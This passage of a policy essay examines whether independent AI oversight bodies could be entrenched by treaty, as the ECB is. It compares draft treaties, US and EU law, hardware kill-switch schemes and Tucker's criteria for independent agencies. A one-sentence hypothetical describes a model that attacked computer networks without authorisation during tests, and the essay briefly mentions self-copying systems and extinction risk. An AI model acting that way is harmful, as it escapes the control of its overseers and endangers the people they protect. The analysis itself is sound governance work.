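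Article 26 of the convention requires each party to have an oversight mechanism that works independently and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This resembles the single treaty sentence that protects the EU's data protection authorities. If the convention enters into force, it will rank above ordinary EU legislation, so the EU probably could not abolish independent oversight of AI just by amending the AI Act. But Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other means they choose, and can withdraw with about three months' notice.

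### What have people proposed?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform when they train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body would track AI chips and could pause a run that worried it.

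The technical body would have strong powers over developers but little protection from the United States and China. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would appoint the body's director for four years, could recall the director without giving a reason, and would set the body's budget. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The ECB would be in a similar position if France and Germany could jointly dismiss its president and either could block a change in interest rates.

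This design seems deliberate, because the two powers would trust their own inspectors more than any international official. The draft protects the limits through vetoes. Neither country could permanently relax them without the other's consent, so they might survive even though the official who administers them could easily lose the job.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a treaty with a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The member states would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. A country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

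Other proposals would make an overseer more independent by giving it a different legal form. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) proposed a European AI agency, more independent than the Commission's own arrangements, that would follow the technology and advise on policy. In July 2026 the US administration was considering a watchdog. Claims Journal (2026) describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Hassabis compared it to Finra, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

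Another Lawfare article favours a similar body because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but cannot dismiss the board of a nonprofit organisation. This would help the board resist a direct order. But under the article's plan, a government supervisor would confirm the board and approve its budget, and the president could dismiss the supervisor. A president who disliked the board's decisions could therefore put pressure on it through the supervisor, which would take longer but probably require little additional legal authority.

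Most of these proposals focus on what the overseer should do and who should take part. Few seem to address how hard the overseer's independence should be to remove, and developed proposals for an AI authority with treaty protection like the ECB's are hard to find.

### What made the ECB's protection bind?

*The Monetary Interregnum* observes that the ECB is far better insulated from elected politicians than any national central bank. The unanimity rule for treaty changes does not explain this by itself, since governments got around another unanimity rule when they froze Russia's assets. Five other features helped the ECB. Any claim about how an AI overseer would fare on each is inference, because no such body has faced a comparable test.

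Article 123 TFEU bans a precise act, central bank lending to governments. When the Commission asked for a backstop for the Ukraine loan, the ECB could cite the ban without arguing about the war. Lending to a government also means much the same today as it did in 1992, although bond purchases have led to repeated litigation. It is harder to write AI rules that are both precise and durable. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is precise, but it would become outdated as better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. A ban on "unsafe systems" would never go out of date, but a minister could always claim that a particular system was safe. Drafters would do better to make the procedure precise, for example by forbidding anyone to release a restricted model without a recorded vote of the overseer's board.

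The ECB can also sue in its own name in a court whose jurisdiction governments cannot refuse. An EU treaty could give an AI overseer the same right. No equivalent court exists globally, and the International Court of Justice can hear only disputes between states that have consented. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would judge alleged violations. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

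Other euro countries have a strong reason to object if one government takes over its central bank, because inflation would spread to them. AI risks also cross borders, so other countries would have a reason to defend the overseer. But their interests are less consistent. A country that creates money for itself harms the other euro countries, whereas a country that uses a risky model in a war it is fighting alongside allies may be defending them, and they might prefer not to object.

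EU members lose a lot by leaving, but an AI treaty that offered only restrictions would be as easy to leave as the landmine ban. The draft treaty would let only members own large clusters of AI chips, so a departing country would have to give up its chips or disable them during a 12-month notice period. This would make leaving harder on paper, but someone would have to enforce it against the United States or China. The draft raises the possibility of sabotage and even military strikes as a last resort, which few governments would risk against a nuclear power. Finke assumes, more cautiously, that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

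The greatest difference is that the Eurosystem controls the money it lends, while an AI overseer normally controls only permission to run a model. Only the Eurosystem can create euro central bank money, so its refusal is enough to stop a loan. If an AI overseer refuses, engineers at the company or the defence ministry can still run the model, and the overseer may not know. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that outside evaluators in the United States get access to models at the companies' discretion, and that independence does little for a body that can examine only what it is shown.

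Hardware might narrow this gap. Finke describes schemes in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several parties to keep working, and data centres in third countries. An overseer with such a key would be closer to the ECB's position. But the technology would have to resist tampering by a state's own engineers, and a country that feared attack would be reluctant to let outsiders switch off its computers.

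### A model for the army

Suppose an overseer has restricted a model because the model attacked computer networks without authorisation during tests. A war begins, and the government orders the overseer to clear the model for use by the armed forces. The overseer's board refuses. The overseer's legal basis determines what the government can lawfully do next.

The table assumes that the overseer's powers cover military use unless the law exempts it. The times are estimates based on past cases and published proposals.

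| Legal basis | Legal act needed | Who can block it | Likely time | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | An order, then dismissal of members who refuse | Nobody at first; the Senate can reject permanent successors | Days | A lawsuit claiming that the clearance breaks the statute |
| EU legislation | None under the present military exemption; without it, an amending law | The European Parliament, or a large enough minority in the Council | None now; otherwise about eight months | Annulment by the Court of Justice, possibly years later |
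| National constitution | An amendment, or an emergency power in the constitution | An opposition with enough seats; sometimes a constitutional court | Weeks if the government has the votes | A court order against an unlawful instruction; often none against an amendment |
| EU treaty article | An amendment that every member state ratifies | Any member state | Two years or more | A lawsuit by the overseer, with an interim order within months |
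| Global treaty with a withdrawal clause | Notice of withdrawal | No other country | Three to 12 months | Sanctions or other countermeasures |

The American government would have the quickest route. After the Slaughter ruling, the president could probably dismiss the overseer's members and put someone more willing in charge. The statute's conditions would still apply, so the new leadership would have to find that the model met them. A court could set aside a clearance that ignored the test results, but only if someone with the right to sue found out about it. Congress might also have let the president waive the conditions for national security, which would leave little to challenge in court.

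A constitution can be amended quickly. In March 2025 Germany amended its Basic Law to exempt much of its defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing. Eight days passed between the first debate in the Bundestag and the final vote in the Bundesrat. The outgoing parliament held the vote because the parties in favour would have lacked a two-thirds majority in the new one. A government at war might assemble such a majority just as fast to remove an overseer's veto over the army.

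The protection of an EU treaty article would depend on its drafting, even though this option looks strongest in the table. A national government could not instruct an EU overseer, so it would probably ignore the overseer at home and invoke Article 346 TFEU, the exception for arms. Software that selects targets or attacks networks fits that exception far better than an interest rate does, although the government would still have to justify its decision to the Court of Justice. A clause that excluded Articles 346 and 347 would prevent this, but it seems very unlikely that all 27 governments would sign it, since they would not accept even an ordinary AI law without a military exemption.

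The global treaty could prevent an immediate lawful clearance, because a country remains bound during its notice period. After that, the other members could only apply pressure. The United States used a withdrawal clause with a notice period to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and President George W. Bush did not ask Congress to vote on leaving. A treaty without a withdrawal clause would be harder to leave. Finke explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then permits withdrawal only if all parties consent, if they intended to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, and Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI.

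In all five cases, the government could also use the model secretly. That would be illegal unless an exemption applied, but courts can do little about it until a whistleblower reveals it or an inspector finds it. A right of access would therefore help the overseer more in this scenario than another year of legal delay.

### Does AI oversight meet Tucker's conditions?

The argument so far holds only if protecting the overseer is desirable. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would insulate a body from politicians only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians have trouble keeping their own promises in that field, and the body need not make big choices about values or about who gains and loses. He also argues that the legislature should give the body a clear objective whose achievement outsiders can monitor.

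Expertise alone does not meet the test. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker points out that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to elected politicians. His point also applies to the many arguments for AI regulators that rest on the complexity of the technology. Supporters of an independent overseer have to show that politicians would make worse decisions even with good advice.

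Supporters of a treaty or constitution can reasonably argue that it would help governments keep their promises. A government may sincerely promise to stop dangerous systems, then make exceptions when it faces a war, an election or a rival's new model. Each exception looks justified at the time, and developers who expect exceptions have less reason to invest in safety. Governments face a similar temptation to cut interest rates before an election. The problem may be worse with AI, because a government can reverse an inflationary policy, though painfully, but may be unable to undo the release of a system that can copy itself.

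The purpose is harder to agree on. Almost nobody wants an AI catastrophe or high inflation, but people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much economic growth they would give up to avoid it. Tucker thinks that financial stability has enough agreement behind it and that environmental policy does not. AI oversight is probably closer to environmental policy at present, unless its purpose is very narrow, such as preventing AI systems from helping to make biological weapons.

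Limits on AI also create winners and losers. A ban on large training runs would favour companies and countries that already have large models. An overseer that also considered jobs or competition would make even more of the choices that Tucker wants elected politicians to make. This is another reason for a narrow mandate, besides the lobbying that a wide one would attract.

Monitoring may be the most serious difficulty. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether a central bank has missed its target. An AI overseer that prevents a disaster has nothing comparable to show. Finke considers using the number of AI-related incidents to decide when to relax restrictions, but notes that a low count under the restrictions would not show that development would be safe without them. More generally, he finds that the measures that are easiest to verify tend to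 be poor measures of the danger.

Tucker's conditions are also about insulation from day-to-day politics and do not by themselves justify entrenchment. He expects the elected assembly to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement. Meeting every condition would justify making an AI overseer independent by statute. Using a treaty requires a further argument, and the best one is probably that a dangerous AI system can harm people in other countries who had no vote on it. A national legislature has no obvious right to accept that risk on their behalf.

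In *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap*, Tucker argues that the general case for independent central banks does not fully apply to the euro area. He thinks the ECB should have an especially tight mandate, but in practice it also acts as the area's emergency economic authority. An AI overseer backed by a treaty could easily end up in the same position, because governments in a crisis would turn to the one body with technical staff and the power to act.

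### Errors, speed and rivals

A treaty would protect an overseer's bad decisions as well as its good ones. The overseer might restrict a harmless model for years or focus on the wrong risk, and all 27 EU countries would have to agree to change its powers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which supports independent AI oversight bodies with powers to compel evidence, warns that too much centralisation can create "brittle single points of failure".

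Genschel and Tesche (2020), in *Supranational agents as de-commitment devices*, argue that the ECB saved the euro in 2012 by flouting the ban on monetary financing, which had become harmful. On this account, an independent body can free governments from an outdated promise that they cannot formally amend. The Court of Justice held that the ECB's programme was lawful, so "flouting" is disputed. But if Genschel and Tesche are right, their argument is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on entrenchment, because an overseer flexible enough to escape a bad rule could also escape a good one.

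Fast technical change makes errors more likely. Scher and colleagues would set their strict limit below the computing used for some models already on the market, partly because they expect algorithms to improve. They would let the technical body's director tighten the limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) recommended watching how existing institutions cope before creating a central one, and suggested a modular structure that could change. That was sensible advice in 2020. Waiting has since become riskier, but the case for a structure that can change has grown stronger.

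A small calculation shows what people disagree about. Suppose that a government gives orders that only an entrenched overseer could block, and that a fraction *q* of them are mistaken. A mistaken order does harm *H* if it goes through, and blocking a justified order costs *C*. Entrenchment then does more good than harm if

$$qH > (1-q)C.$$

When *H* is ten times *C*, entrenchment is worthwhile if more than one order in 11 is mistaken. When the two are equal, more than half of the orders must be mistaken. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, which would make *H* enormous. A government that expects to lose a war without the model would consider *C* enormous too. The choice of legal form cannot settle that disagreement, and in a real emergency the government itself would estimate both numbers.

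Rivals outside the treaty raise *C*. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, so a country that had to wait two years for a treaty amendment could lose a lead of that size long before the amendment took effect. His four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which an outsider starts building a large data centre, since the fastest one so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues want 12 months because inspectors would need time to remove or disable the departing country's chips. A shorter notice period helps a member respond to outsiders but gives the other members less protection against the country that leaves. A treaty can ease this conflict only by including nearly every country that could build advanced AI systems. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no capable rival remained outside.

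### Which parts could a treaty entrench?

Drafters do not have to entrench everything. The arguments about error and speed apply mainly to technical rules, such as computing limits, test methods and lists of restricted systems, and much less to the overseer's tenure and access. A fixed term for board members, dismissal only by a court, a secure budget, a right to inspect models and data centres, and a right to sue will probably make as much sense in 20 years as they do today.

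The EU already divides the ECB's rules in this way, and the AI Act does something similar within ordinary law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can adjust that threshold without a new law.

A government could exploit this division by leaving the overseer fully independent and raising the limit until no model needed its approval. To prevent that, the treaty could let the overseer set the technical rules within a narrow purpose, such as preventing mass casualties, and allow the legislature to overrule it only by a public vote. The overseer would then have more discretion than Tucker would like, but elected politicians could still correct it without amending the treaty.

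The overseer's entrenched protection could also expire after, say, ten years unless it was renewed, so that an early mistake would do less lasting harm. Finke warns that a fixed end date gives lobbyists time to prepare and lets developers plan to expand as soon as the limits lapse. Those risks would be smaller if only the overseer's protection came up for renewal and the restrictions on AI stayed in force.

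The military exemption is the hardest part. Few states would sign an absolute ban on clearing restricted models for the armed forces, and a general exemption would leave the most dangerous uses without oversight. A possible compromise is a limited override like the Treasury's reserve power over the Bank of England. The cabinet could clear a model for 28 days in an order that named the responsible minister, and only parliament could extend the clearance. A court would review the secret evidence, and the overseer would keep its access to the model throughout. Tucker wants legislatures to decide before an emergency how politicians may extend an independent body's powers, and the same reasoning applies to suspending them.

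Such a clause would not stop a government that wanted the model for a month, and a month might be enough to do irreversible damage. Parliament might also renew the order each time, as French governments have renewed their data storage decrees every year. But the overseer would know which model the army was using and could report its test results to the court and parliament, which it cannot do under the AI Act's exemption.
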